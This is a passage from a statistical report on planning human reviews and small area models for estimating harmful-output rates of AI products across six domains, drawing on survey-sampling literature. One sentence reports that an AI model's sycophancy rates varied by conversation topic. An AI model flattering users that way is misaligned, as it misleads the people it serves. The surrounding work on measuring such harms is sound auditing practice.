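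The Bayesian version is still limited by the information in six domains. With a flat prior on σ², it needs at least three more domains than coefficients to give a valid answer, and with six domains the prior will influence the result considerably. After a few monthly rounds, the organisation would do better to estimate σ from all the rounds, provided the judge has not changed.

### Domains with no harmful transcripts

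The Fay–Herriot model also requires a sampling variance, ψ, for every domain. Putting the observed rate into the variance formula gives a ψ of zero when reviewers find no harm, which makes the shrinkage weight 1. If all 71 coding agent reviews are clean, the model therefore estimates a rate of exactly 0% with no sampling error, and it borrows nothing from the other domains even though coding agents most need it. Under the 2,400-review plan, at least one of the six domains will have a clean sample in about 96% of audits.

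Plugged-in variances give low estimates too much weight even when the sample contains some harm, because a low estimate comes with a low variance. Suppose general chat has 177 reviews and a true rate of 0.5%, the model's prediction is also 0.5%, and σ is 0.5 points.

| Harmful transcripts found | Direct estimate | Shrinkage weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.56% | 0.44 | 0.53% |
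| 2 | 1.13% | 0.28 | 0.68% |
| 3 | 1.69% | 0.21 | 0.75% |

The model shrinks high results towards the prediction but leaves zeros unchanged. The combined estimate therefore averages 0.35% over repeated samples, although the true value and the prediction are both 0.5%.

The same problem occurs in health surveys. Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, studied wasting (low weight for height) among children under five in Zambia, where the national rate was 4.2%. The usual formula gave no usable variance in 24 of 115 districts, either because the survey had visited only one cluster of households or because every cluster had the same rate. They add a small amount of invented "phantom" data with the national urban or rural rate, then recalculate the variance. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025)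 uses a similar fix for 12 of 300 areas.

Adding phantom data keeps the estimated variance above zero, but the estimate can still be too small. Adding ten phantom reviews at the overall rate of 0.48% to the coding agent's 71 clean ones gives a standard error of 0.27 points, when the true figure is 0.53. The shrinkage weight would then be 0.77 instead of 0.47. A planner can instead calculate ψ from a reasonable anticipated rate or from the rate the model predicts.

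Survey statisticians often smooth the variances across domains for the same reason. Čiginas, working with unemployment rates in Lithuanian municipalities, fits a curve relating the estimated variances to population size and uses the fitted values. He notes that the usual MSE estimates still tend to be too low because they ignore the error in ψ.

### The binomial-logit model

A better model for rare events works with the count of harmful transcripts directly. If reviewers read nᵢ transcripts and find xᵢ harmful ones,

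xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

log(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁zᵢ + uᵢ

The left side of the second line is the logit, or log-odds, of the true rate. It can take any value, while pᵢ always stays between 0 and 1. The random effect uᵢ again has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, now measured in log-odds. The model needs no ψ because the binomial distribution already implies how much a count varies at each rate. A clean sample is handled like any other count, and is more likely when the true rate is low.

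For rare harms, it also makes more sense to express the spread in log-odds than in percentage points. A σ of 0.5 percentage points around a prediction of 0.2% would allow many negative rates. With a σ of 0.8 in log-odds, about two thirds of domains have true rates within a factor of 2.2 of the model's central prediction.

The estimate has no simple formula. Pfeffermann explains that, for given β and σ, it is a ratio of two integrals that a computer has to approximate. In effect, the computer averages over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that agree with both the prediction and the count. Suppose the central prediction for the coding agent is 0.3% and σ is 0.8. Before any reviews, the average of the possible rates is 0.41%. After 71 clean reviews the estimate falls to 0.34%, and after 1,000 it would fall to 0.14%. The direct estimate would be 0% in both cases.

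*Multidimensional Poverty Mapping for Small Areas* (Das, Deepawansa and Lahiri, 2025) keeps normal sampling errors for the direct estimates but puts the true rates on the logit scale. This keeps the true rates between 0 and 1, but the analyst must still supply the sampling variances. Taking the logit of the direct estimates is worse for an audit, because an estimate of zero has a logit of minus infinity.

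The binomial-logit model generally ignores how the sample was drawn, as *A Two-Stage Bayesian Small Area Estimation Approach for Proportions* (2023) points out. This is harmless when auditors take a simple random sample in each domain, but if reviewers read flagged transcripts more often than the rest, the raw counts will overstate the rate.

One remedy is to include in the model whatever determined each transcript's chance of selection. *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (Parker, Janicki and Holan, 2019) describes this approach for models of individual responses. The approach is usually limited because analysts rarely know everything that went into the survey's design, but an organisation that drew its own sample does. It can model flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, then combine the two rates, weighting each by that group's known share of the domain.

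Even with a binomial model, six domains provide little information about σ, and clean samples provide even less about whether the domains' rates differ.

### Choosing covariates

Pfeffermann stresses that even the most elaborate model helps little in a domain with few observations unless the covariates predict the outcome well. The covariates must also be known for the whole domain. Čiginas took his from official registers, which gave the share of registered unemployed people and of people paying social insurance in each municipality. In his simulations of 30 municipalities, the Fay–Herriot model cut the average error for unemployment from 2.48 to 1.79 percentage points, and from 3.85 to 2.67 points in the third of municipalities with the smallest samples.

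The judge's flag rate is the closest thing an AI audit has to such a register. It should usually be the first choice because the judge screens for the same harm as the reviewers, but it requires many judge labels. When the judge flags 1.2% of transcripts, the flag rate from a sample of 2,000 has a standard error of 0.24 points, half the σ assumed here. Labelling 20,000 transcripts reduces the standard error to 0.08 points.

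A domain's mix of topics can improve estimates where the judge's errors vary. Anthropic found that sycophancy rates varied widely by topic, so the share of conversations about relationships, for example, can help predict a domain's rate. The shares of users who are under 18 or who use the product professionally may also help. These characteristics overlap with the flag rate, and an organisation with six domains can't reliably estimate a coefficient for each. It could combine several into one risk score, with weights from earlier audits.

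A domain's position in a product hierarchy can enter the model differently. If several domains belong to the same product family, the model can add a random effect that they all share:

pᵢ = β₀ + β₁zᵢ + v(family of i) + uᵢ

A domain then borrows most from others in its own family. For instance, if the judge flags too much in every companionship product, the shared effect can account for the error. But the analyst must also estimate the spread between families, which requires several families with several domains in each. The running example has too few domains for this.

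### A benchmark with known answers

Kawano and colleagues measured how much each of these components contributes. They took 9,324 questions from five public benchmarks, divided into 34 task types, and estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's language model phi-4 on each type. In each of 100 trials, they drew 932 labels, about 27 per task type, and compared the resulting estimates with the true accuracies, which they knew because they already had every answer.

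Of the three sources of auxiliary information tested, the strongest was historical difficulty, the share of earlier models that had answered the question correctly. It had a correlation of 0.61 with phi-4's results on individual questions. The other two sources each used the answers of one earlier model. The correlation was 0.31 for a mathematics specialist and 0.33 for a small generalist.

The table adds the components one at a time. Each figure is the root mean squared error across task types, in percentage points.

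| Estimator | Specialist | Generalist | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Fay–Herriot, no covariate | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Plus tuned correction of the direct estimates | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Plus the auxiliary's domain average as covariate | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Plus the benchmark hierarchy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Kawano and colleagues call the fourth version prediction-powered smoothing. It uses the auxiliary information twice, once to make each domain's own estimate more precise and once to improve the prediction that the model shrinks that estimate towards. With historical difficulty and the hierarchy, the error, measured as a proportion, fell from 0.082 to 0.059. Direct estimates would have needed about 1.7 times as many labels to match that.

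Pooling alone accounted for only about 7% of the improvement, while the two uses of historical difficulty accounted for nearly 90%. This is probably because phi-4's accuracy varied widely between task types, so the overall average was a poor prediction for any one of them and the shrinkage weights stayed close to 1. Pooling without a covariate also helps little in the running example, where σ is 1.1 points, γ is 0.81, and the model lowers the typical error only from 0.53 to 0.50.

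The specialist and the generalist predicted individual questions almost equally well, but the generalist's averages were a much more useful covariate. The specialist did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its average misrepresented phi-4's accuracy on whole groups of tasks. The hierarchy corrected part of this error, which is why it helped the specialist most. An organisation choosing between two judges should therefore check how well their domain averages track the human rates, as well as how often they agree with reviewers on single transcripts.

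A hierarchy does not always help. On PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, Kawano and colleagues estimated average satisfaction in 63 domains on a scale of 1 to 100. With an automated judge as the only auxiliary, adding the hierarchy reduced the error from 2.25 to 1.94 points. When they also used characteristics of the responses, adding it increased the error from 1.53 to 1.72. One of those characteristics was whether the user had picked the response over the alternatives, which is close to being a rating itself, and few audits of harmful output will have a covariate that good. Kawano and colleagues choose between such models with a validation score calculated from the sample.

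Neither dataset resembles an audit of six domains with rare harms. If sampling variances are equal, estimating a model with one covariate loses only about an eighth of the ideal gain with 34 domains, but two thirds with six. Labels for correctness and satisfaction are also far more informative than labels from a sample in which nearly every transcript is harmless. For rare harms, the covariate will probably matter more than correcting each direct estimate. Correction does little where most of the judge's flags are false, as in the coding agent, but the judge's domain averages can still be good predictors if false flags are about equally common in every domain. In PRISM, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the domain averages.

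## Minimum reviews per domain under a model-based accuracy threshold

The 2,400-review plan gives every domain a direct standard error of 0.53 points, and a small area model then lowers the typical error a little. A planner can instead assume from the start that a model will produce the estimates, and look for the fewest reviews that keep its error within the target. *Defining Ad-Hoc Sampling Designs for Small Area Estimation* (Falorsi, Falorsi and colleagues, 2025) builds a sampling design this way in two steps. The allocation step finds the minimum-cost sample sizes that control the accuracy of the model-based estimator. The selection step ensures that the sample has the planned size for each level of the model's random effects. If the model has one random effect per domain, each domain gets its planned number of reviews.

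*Defining the sample designs for small area estimation* (Falorsi, Falorsi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, notes that statisticians often treat small areas purely as an estimation problem and make up for small samples with data from other areas or periods. If the sampling frame has a domain indicator for every unit, the designer can instead fix each small area's sample size in advance, which makes the estimates much more accurate. Business registers contain such indicators, and household surveys can have them for geographical domains. The calculations below assume that the organisation's log has them too.

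### Capping the model's error

The problem looks like the one for direct estimates, with the mean squared error (MSE) of the model-based estimate in place of the sampling variance. The planner minimises the total cost Σ cᵢnᵢ while keeping

MSEᵢ ≤ τᵢ²

in every domain. The MSE is an average over the rates that the model considers possible, so meeting the limit does not guarantee the same accuracy in a domain that the model predicts badly. It also depends on the between-domain spread σ, which the planner has to supply.

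Falorsi and Righi (2008), in *A balanced sampling approach for multi-way stratification designs for small area estimation*, give a procedure for a simple model of the Fay–Herriot type. They work with business surveys, where the number of domains can be very large (Italy's structural business statistics have 1,821). When direct estimates for one set of domains would need more sample than the budget allows, they cap the model's MSE for those domains instead. The procedure takes σ as known and repeats four steps:

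1. Find the cheapest allocation that keeps the variance of every direct estimate within its limit.
2. From those sample sizes, calculate each domain's sampling variance ψ, its shrinkage weight γ and the MSE of its model-based estimate.
3. Divide the MSE by ψ to get the fraction of the sampling variance that remains after the model has helped.
4. Multiply the variances in the allocation problem by that fraction and solve it again. The new sample sizes change ψ, so return to step 2 until the sizes stop moving.

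With a target of 0.5 points, a σ of 1 point and only the leading term of the MSE, the calculation for the companionship domain starts at 1,164 reviews before the finite-population correction. The next rounds give 931, 887, 876 and 874, and the result settles at 873.

### The minimum-size rule

For the leading term, algebra gives the final number without any repetition. That term is γψ, or σ²ψ/(σ²+ψ), and its reciprocal is a simple sum:

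1/MSE = 1/ψ + 1/σ²

The domain's own reviews contribute 1/ψ and the model's prediction contributes 1/σ². To meet the target, the two must add up to at least 1/τ². Writing S² for p(1−p), so that ψ is S²/n, gives

n ≥ S²(1/τ² − 1/σ²)

A direct estimate would need S²/τ² reviews, so the prediction replaces S²/σ² of them. In companionship, with σ at 1 point, it replaces 0.0291/0.01², or 291 reviews. In the coding agent it replaces only 20, because that domain needs few reviews to begin with. As with direct estimates, the finite-population correction divides the result by 1 + n/N.

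| Domain | Reviews for a direct estimate | Minimum with a model, σ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 199 | 150 |
| Coding agent | 80 | 60 |
| Customer support | 199 | 150 |
| Companionship | 1,142 | 861 |
| Medical information | 755 | 572 |
| School tutoring | 314 | 248 |
| All domains | 2,689 | 2,041 |

The original target of 0.5 points now fits the budget, with 359 reviews to spare. The division among domains has hardly changed, and companionship and medical information still take 70% of the reviews. Every domain has the same τ and σ, so the rule cuts all six samples by about the same proportion. It would favour some domains over others only if the planner expected the model to predict them better. As with direct estimates, costs don't affect the division.

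Before the finite-population correction, the minimum sample size under the rule is 1 − τ²/σ² times the direct sample size, or 75% of it here. At that minimum, the shrinkage weight γ equals the same fraction. If the rule cuts a domain's reviews by 80%, the model's prediction therefore gets 80% of the weight in that domain's estimate.

### When the rule asks for no reviews

The total depends heavily on σ, especially when σ is close to the target.

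| Between-domain spread σ (points) | Weight on the domain's own data | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 31% | 850 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 1,526 |
| 1 | 75% | 2,041 |
| 1.5 | 89% | 2,403 |
| 2 | 94% | 2,528 |
| No model | 100% | 2,689 |

When σ is 0.5 points, the rule requires no reviews in any domain. The prediction alone has a typical error of σ, so when σ equals the target τ, the prediction already meets the target and 1/τ² − 1/σ² is zero. For a smaller σ, the formula gives a negative number. A σ of 0.5 is plausible, since it is the value used earlier for a model with the judge's averages as its covariate.

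An auditor should reject this answer, because the model can predict a domain's rate only after human labels have shown how the judge's averages relate to reviewers' judgments, and with no reviews there are no such labels. The leading term does not reflect this requirement because it is calculated as if the regression were known. The claimed accuracy would also depend entirely on an assumed σ that the audit could not check. If σ were actually 1 point, every estimate would have twice the reported error, and the auditor could not detect this from the data.

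Assuming a σ slightly above the target causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the planner assumes a σ of 0.6 points and schedules 850 reviews, and the analyst uses the same σ to set the weights. The reported error is 0.5 points, but if the true σ is 1 point, the real error is 0.75 points. If the planner instead assumes 1 point and the true σ is 0.6, the error is 0.42 points with the right weights, and the only harm is that the organisation has read more transcripts than necessary.

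### Errors that the rule leaves out

Even with the right σ, 2,041 reviews do not quite meet the target, because the analyst has to estimate the model from the same labels. The simplest model predicts one common rate for all six domains. For this model, adding the error from estimating the regression, which Falorsi and Righi include in their MSE, raises the minimum to 2,178 reviews. They leave out the error from estimating σ. Adding that as well, with the equal-variance formula that Datta and Ghosh derive, raises the minimum to 2,408.

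So the model saves 281 reviews compared with direct estimation, less than the 648 calculated from the leading term. The difference is large because there are only six domains. With 60, the model would achieve 95% of the ideal gain instead of half. The minimum-size rule is therefore a good approximation for an organisation with dozens of domains, but only a lower bound for one with six.

### Dividing a fixed budget by priority

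An organisation with a budget of 2,400 reviews can instead minimise a weighted sum of the domains' model-based errors. *Sample Size Calculation for Small-Area Estimation* (Longford, 2006) gives each area a priority equal to its population raised to a power q between 0 and 2. Setting q = 0 gives every area equal priority, while q = 2 makes the allocation for direct estimates proportional to population when all areas have the same variance. A separate weight sets the importance of the national estimate.

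With no weight on the national estimate, the best allocation has a closed form. In the notation used here, and allowing S² to differ between domains,

nᵢ = K × Nᵢ^(q/2) × Sᵢ − Sᵢ²/σ²

where K is whatever makes the sample sizes add up to the budget. The first term is the allocation for direct estimates. The second subtracts the reviews that the prediction replaces, and the larger K then shares them out again by priority. When a domain's priority is low, the second term can exceed the first and the formula gives a negative sample size. Longford reads this as a sign that the area is "not worth sampling".

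This happens in the running example at q = 1, which *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* calls a sensible compromise in many cases. School tutoring's calculated allocation is −50 reviews, so the planner sets it to zero and divides the budget among the other five domains. The table shows the number of reviews, followed by the model-based error in percentage points, calculated from the leading term with σ set to 1 point.

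| Domain | Minimum-size rule | Equal priorities (q = 0) | Traffic priorities (q = 1) | Traffic priorities with a 0.5-point cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 150 (0.50) | 318 (0.37) | 1,200 (0.20) | 406 (0.33) |
| Coding agent | 60 (0.50) | 213 (0.29) | 481 (0.20) | 163 (0.33) |
| Customer support | 150 (0.50) | 318 (0.37) | 434 (0.32) | 150 (0.50) |
| Companionship | 861 (0.50) | 598 (0.57) | 233 (0.75) | 861 (0.50) |
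| Medical information | 572 (0.50) | 534 (0.51) | 52 (0.89) | 572 (0.50) |
| School tutoring | 248 (0.50) | 419 (0.38) | 0 (1.00) | 248 (0.50) |
| All domains | 2,041 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

Molefe, Shangodoyin and Clark call the possibility of a stratum with no sample an "unappealing property" of this kind of allocation. The problem is more serious in an audit, because it leaves the smallest domain, school tutoring, with no human labels. Pfeffermann points out that design-based theory provides no way to estimate an area with no sample, so the model's prediction would be the only estimate. School tutoring would also contribute nothing to the estimate of σ.

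*Model-assisted optimal allocation* addresses this by keeping the weighted sum but capping each domain's error. Its criterion is the anticipated MSE, which averages over the samples the design could draw and the true values possible under the model. This suits planning, when neither the sample nor the true values are known. The study applies the method to the 26 cantons of Switzerland with a sample of 10,000 people. Without a cap and with no weight on the national estimate, the worst canton's relative error is 6.6% at q = 0.5 and 15.6% at q = 2. The 15.6% is the formula's value for a sample of one person.

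A cap of 8% on every canton's relative error is equivalent to a minimum of 113 people per canton. The minimum-size rule gives the same number. The study sets the total variance to 1 and the share between cantons to 0.025, so S² is 0.975, σ² is 0.025, and 0.975 × (1/0.08² − 1/0.025) is 113.3. The cap raises the weighted sum of errors by 4% at q = 2 and by at most 1.4% at smaller values of q. The increase is small because the largest cantons have far more sample than they need and lose little precision when their samples shrink.

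Longford concluded that planners dividing a Swiss sample among cantons could largely ignore the model. In one example, switching from direct to model-based estimates changed Zürich's allocation from 1,199.5 people to 1,219.5 and the smallest canton's from 81.6 to 73.4. This conclusion holds when σ²/S² is above about 0.05 and the samples are large enough to outweigh the model's prediction, but it does not carry over to rare harms. In companionship, σ²/S² is 0.0034 even with σ at 1 point, so after a few hundred reviews much of the weight is still on the prediction.

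In *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, Keto and Pahkinen (2017) used a Finnish register of apartments for sale to test whether an allocation designed for a model produces better model-based estimates. They derived an allocation from the model and estimator that the survey would use, and compared it with six existing allocations, including the one from *Model-assisted optimal allocation*. Their method gave the most accurate area totals. They calculated the sample sizes for all but equal and proportional allocation from an auxiliary variable in the register, as a real planner would have to.

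An organisation could simulate its audit in the same way before paying any reviewers. It would treat the judge's labels as human labels, draw many samples from the log under each candidate allocation, fit the model to each sample and compare the estimates with the judge's averages over the full log. The simulation would be too optimistic about domains like the coding agent, where the judge flags about six times as many transcripts as are harmful, so a sample usually includes at least one flagged transcript.

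### Cutting a finished design by 80%

Much larger savings than 24% appear in the survey literature. Tam starts from the 91,308 people that Bethel's method requires for a synthetic labour-force survey and asks how many a Bayesian small area model could do without. The procedure draws smaller and smaller subsamples from the full sample, fits the model to each, and accepts a reduction only if it passes four gates:

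- The model's coefficient of variation (CV) meets the original limits, both nationally and in every domain.
- The fitting algorithm has converged.
- The national estimate is within 5% of the truth.
- The domain estimates are close enough to the truth, with an error of at most 25% in the worst domain.

The variable that allows the smallest reduction sets the sample size for all three, which came to 18,262 people, a cut of 80%. Tam then repeated the sampling 1,000 times. The CV limits held in at least 95% of replications for each variable, and the 95% intervals contained the true value between 93% and 100% of the time. For unemployment, the rarest outcome, the worst domain's error averaged 18.4%.

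One illustrative sample did much worse. Tam reports a 43% error for unemployment in one domain and attributes it to shrinkage, because that domain really does differ from the others. But the reported estimate is 0.014 and the reported true value is 0.018, which is an error of only 22%. Rounding cannot explain the gap between 22% and 43%, so at least one of the three reported figures is wrong. An error of 43% would also have failed the fourth gate.

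The simulated populations suit the method because Tam generated the employment and unemployment data from the same kind of logit-normal model that the procedure fits. Tam leaves tests with a deliberately wrong model to future work. Results on a second synthetic population, of two million people, are a reason for more caution. The procedure cut the sample by 85% in four scenarios, including one that doubled the spread between domains. Tam says the model adapts to a larger spread by estimating a larger σ, but the reported estimate fell from 0.159 to 0.153 in log-odds. After the 85% cut, σ accounted for about 95% of the model's reported variance for a stratum, so a gate on the reported CV mostly checks whether σ is small.

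The third and fourth gates could catch a σ that is too small, but they compare the estimates with the truth. In a real survey, Tam would substitute direct estimates from the previous round. A statistical office has these from a large earlier sample. An organisation planning its first audit has none, and after the first round its direct estimates would have standard errors of half a point or more. In the running example, an 80% cut would leave roughly 550 reviews, and the minimum-size rule would justify that cut only if σ were 0.56 points, which nobody could verify with six domains.

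### Choosing σ before the first audit

Longford advises taking σ from other surveys of the same or a related population, then checking how the allocation changes across plausible values. An organisation can do this from its second round onwards, but six domains are too few to estimate σ precisely. Suppose reviewers had read every transcript, so that all six rates were known exactly, and the rates' distances from a line fitted to the judge's averages gave an estimated σ of 0.5 points. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the upper 90% confidence limit for σ would still be 0.97 points.

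The judge's labels can provide a first guess at σ before anyone reads a transcript. In the running example, the judge's averages for the six domains have a standard deviation of 0.97 points, which is a reasonable σ for a model with no covariate. This guess is too high if the judge's false-positive rate varies between domains independently of the harm, and too low if the judge misses most of the harm in the worst domains. The labels can't provide σ for a model that uses the judge's averages as a covariate, because they don't show how far human rates depart from the judge's predictions.

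Experience with similar models can also suggest a value for σ. When planning estimates of long-term illness for small areas in northern England, Dutey-Magni expected from earlier work that the variance between areas would be about 0.1 in log-odds after accounting for covariates, which makes σ about 0.32. Nobody has a comparable record for harmful output across AI products.

It is safer to guess σ too high than too low. Planning for a σ of 2 points instead of 1 adds 487 reviews. Planning for 0.6 when the true value is 1 saves 1,191 reviews but makes the organisation's actual errors 50% larger than those it reports. A σ of 1 point is a defensible choice here because it is close to the spread of the judge's averages and assumes that using the judge as a covariate barely helps.

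A planner who doesn't trust any single assumed value can use a distribution instead. Dutey-Magni's method starts from a design prior, which describes the rates that the planner considers possible. A computer draws a set of true rates from this prior, simulates a sample of a given size, fits the model and counts the estimates whose relative error exceeds 20%. Repeating this many times shows how often that sample size fails. The computer then tries a larger or smaller size, halving the search range each time, until it finds approximately the smallest size with an acceptable risk of failure. The method grew out of similar work on clinical audits that compare hospitals.

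For 1,956 areas and six age groups, the search started with a simulated pilot of 146,574 people and ended at a sample size of 394,103. The design prior can be separate from the prior used in the final analysis, so an organisation could use last month's results to plan this month's audit without letting them influence this month's estimates.

The minimum-size rule sets S² from one anticipated rate, so it requires too few reviews in a domain with more harm than expected, where the variance is larger. Suppose companionship's possible rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 point. After the 861 reviews that the rule requires, the analyst's reported error will be above 0.5 points whenever the updated estimate is above 3%, which will happen in nearly half of audits. Keeping the error within 0.5 points in 95% of audits would take about 1,500 reviews. This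 budget can't cover that many, so the organisation has to accept that its estimates will be least precise in the domains where it finds the most harm.

Dutey-Magni also checked the model against census data and found that a larger sample did little to reduce its error. With a 2% sample, a model with covariates had a typical error 72% below that of the direct estimates. Doubling the sample to 4% cut the direct estimates' error by 29%, but the model's by less than 3%. Almost all of the model's remaining error was bias, which averaged 5% to 20% of the true prevalence. The estimates followed the model's prediction so closely that more data barely changed them, and in some clusters of neighbouring areas that prediction was persistently wrong.

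### Spending the remaining 359 reviews

The organisation could spread its spare reviews over all six domains in proportion to their minimums, which would almost exactly reproduce the 2,400-review plan. With σ at 1 point and a model that predicts one common rate, the error in every domain would then be 0.50 points, including the error from estimating the model. The leading term omits that estimation error, and the extra reviews would offset it.

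Alternatively, the organisation could follow traffic priorities above the cap, which would give 256 of the spare reviews to general chat and 103 to the coding agent. This would make sense if it also published an overall rate.

The greatest weakness of the minimum sizes is that they depend on the anticipated rates, and neither choice addresses this. The coding agent gets only 60 reviews because the planner expects a rate of 0.2%. If all 60 are clean, the domain's own data rule out only rates above 4.9%, but the organisation is running this audit to find domains with rates of several percent. A floor on reviews in every domain protects against wrong guesses about both the rate and σ. The spare 359 reviews could raise the floor to about 240.

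| Domain | Minimum-size rule | Final reviews | Direct standard error | Model-based error, σ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 150 | 240 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Coding agent | 60 | 239 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Customer support | 150 | 240 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Companionship | 861 | 861 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Medical information | 572 | 572 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| School tutoring | 248 | 248 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| All domains | 2,041 | 2,400 | | |

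The last column again shows only the leading term. Including the error from estimating the model, companionship's error is about 0.54 points, slightly above the target. If the model proves useless, the organisation can fall back on the direct estimate, which has a standard error of 0.58 points. In return, finding no harm in the coding agent's 239 reviews would now rule out rates above 1.2%. If the coding agent's true rate were 3% instead of 0.2%, a sample of 60 would miss the harm completely in 16% of audits, compared with less than 0.1% for a sample of 239.

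## What the model's accuracy figure means for a single unusual domain

The minimum-size rule limits the model-based MSE, γψ, which is an average over every rate possible under the model. For an auditor worried about one product, the relevant error is the design-based MSE, which keeps that product's true rate fixed and averages only over the samples that reviewers might have drawn.

### The error when the true rate is fixed

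Let v be the domain's true departure from its prediction, so that a domain predicted at 1% with a true rate of 4% has a v of 3 points. The estimate gives the prediction a weight of 1−γ, so on average it misses the true rate by (1−γ)v. Sampling adds a variance of γ²ψ. The design-based MSE is therefore

γ²ψ + (1−γ)²v²

Rao, Rubin-Bleuer and Estevao (2018), in *Measuring uncertainty associated with model-based small area estimators*, derive an expression of the same form for models of individual responses. Replacing v² in the expression with its average value, σ², gives γψ again. The reported figure is therefore correct for a domain that departs from its prediction by exactly σ, too high for domains closer to their predictions, and too low for those further away.

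A direct estimate has an MSE of ψ regardless of the departure v, so the model-based estimate is more accurate when v² is less than 2σ² + ψ. With σ at 1 point and the 297 reviews that the minimum-size rule gives a 1% domain, v can be up to about 1.5 points in either direction before the direct estimate becomes more accurate. If the random effects are normal, seven domains in eight fall within that limit. The eighth is equally likely to be much safer or much more harmful than predicted, and the audit is meant to find the harmful ones.

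### A domain predicted at 1% with a true rate of 4%

Suppose the planner anticipates a rate of 1%, the model predicts the same, and the target is an error of 0.5 points. With σ at 1 point, the rule requires 297 reviews and gives the domain's own data a weight of 0.75. If the true rate is 4%, the estimate averages

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25%

and its typical error is about 1.1 points, more than twice the reported 0.5. If the planner had assumed a σ of 0.7 points, the rule would have required 194 reviews with a weight of 0.49. The estimate would then average about 2.5%, and its typical error would be about 1.7 points.

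The errors have two causes. The planner calculated the sampling variance at a rate of 1%, but labels vary more at 4%, so the direct standard error with 297 reviews is 1.14 points instead of 0.58. Shrinkage also pulls the estimate towards a prediction that is 3 points too low. The table corrects these causes one at a time and gives the errors in percentage points.

| What the calculation assumes | σ = 1, 297 reviews | σ = 0.7, 194 reviews |
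|---|---|---|
| Variance at 1%, average departure (the reported error) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance at 4%, average departure | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Variance at 1%, departure of 3 points | 0.87 | 1.57 |
| Variance at 4%, departure of 3 points (the real error) | 1.14 | 1.68 |

With σ at 1 point, the two causes matter about equally. With σ at 0.7, shrinkage causes most of the error, and the direct estimate, with a standard error of 1.41 points, would be more accurate than the model's. An interval of 1.96 reported errors either side of the estimate should contain the true rate 95% of the time, but here it would do so about 61% of the time with 297 reviews and 25% with 194.

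Recalculating ψ at the observed rate after the audit corrects the variance but makes the estimate worse. At a rate of 4%, the larger ψ cuts the weight on the domain's own data from 0.75 to 0.44. The estimate then averages 2.3%, and its typical error rises from 1.1 to about 1.8 points, although the reported error rises only to 0.75 points. The Fay–Herriot formula gives the prediction more weight when the sampling variance is larger, even if the variance is larger because the prediction was wrong.

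Under a normal model with σ = 1 point, only about one domain in 740 would be at least 3 points above its prediction, which is why such domains add so little to the average. Whether they are that rare in practice depends on why predictions fail. A new type of harm that the judge doesn't recognise could push one domain far above its prediction and leave the others unchanged.

### Coverage in domains far from their predictions

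Intervals can be unreliable even for a domain that departs only moderately from its prediction. Lyu and Welsh (2022), in *Small Area Estimation using EBLUPs under the Nested Error Regression Model*, treated 4,022 responses to a US survey of spending on fresh milk products as a complete population and drew 1,000 samples from it. They fitted a model with a random effect for each of 34 states and calculated three kinds of 95% interval. All three contained the true mean more than 95% of the time in 25 states, but only 36% to 80% of the time in three others, depending on the state and the interval. Those three states were 1.1 to 1.3 times σ from their predictions, but with about 30 to 40 responses each, their own data had a weight of roughly 0.4.

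The milk data did not fit the model perfectly, so Lyu and Welsh repeated the exercise with artificial populations for which the model was correct. The same failures appeared when responses varied much more within areas than between them. Lyu and Welsh explain that a model-based simulation generates new random effects for every replication, so an area that is extreme in one replication is ordinary in the next and its errors average out. When the population is fixed, an extreme area stays extreme, and the model shifts its estimate in the same direction for every sample.

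In the milk data, the variance within states was about 49 times the variance between them. In audits of rare harm, the corresponding ratio is 99 for a domain with a 1% harm rate and a σ of 1 percentage point. Larger samples offset this, which is why the weight in the example is 0.75 rather than 0.4.

Tam's August 2026 case study, *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, tested the method behind the 80% cut in sample size on further populations and found similar failures in a design with a very small sample. On synthetic data, the intervals for domains became less reliable when the true differences between domains were unusually small. Neither a weaker prior nor a standard correction to the MSE reliably fixed this, and Tam attributes it to shrinkage. When σ is small, the model gives the domains' own data very little weight, and even a small departure from the model can be large compared with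 the reported error.

Tam then used an extract from Australia's 2021 census, with the eight states and territories as domains. The sample could not be reduced when each domain's relative error was limited to 8%. When Tam instead used the 25% limit that the Australian Bureau of Statistics publishes for state estimates, the sample fell from 42,018 people to 4,203. National estimates were still within 1% of the truth, but in New South Wales the interval for employment contained the true value in only 70% of 50 fresh samples.

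The shared prediction for New South Wales was almost 2 points from the true employment rate, and the state's own data had a weight of only 0.20 to 0.25, so most of that gap remained in the estimate. Western Australia's data had about the same weight, but its prediction was within half a point of the true rate. A small sample doesn't explain the problem in New South Wales, which is the largest of the eight domains. The width of the interval doesn't explain it either, because the estimates varied between samples about as much as the model reported.

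Giving each state its own intercept in the regression raised coverage in New South Wales to 98%. That figure came from the same samples that had revealed the problem, so Tam drew 50 new ones and fitted the model with separately written code. Coverage in the new samples was 86%, but with only 50 of them, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 94%. This is a clear improvement on 70%, but it doesn't establish that the intervals are fully reliable.

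Separate intercepts are less useful in an audit of six domains. Tam's model had random effects for 55 strata within the states, so it could still borrow strength after each state had its own intercept. In a model with one random effect per domain, separate intercepts leave nothing to shrink towards. Lyu and Welsh tried this by treating the area effects as fixed, and coverage was generally good. In an audit, this would bring back the direct estimate, with a tuned correction if the judge has labelled the transcripts.

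### The case for reporting the average error

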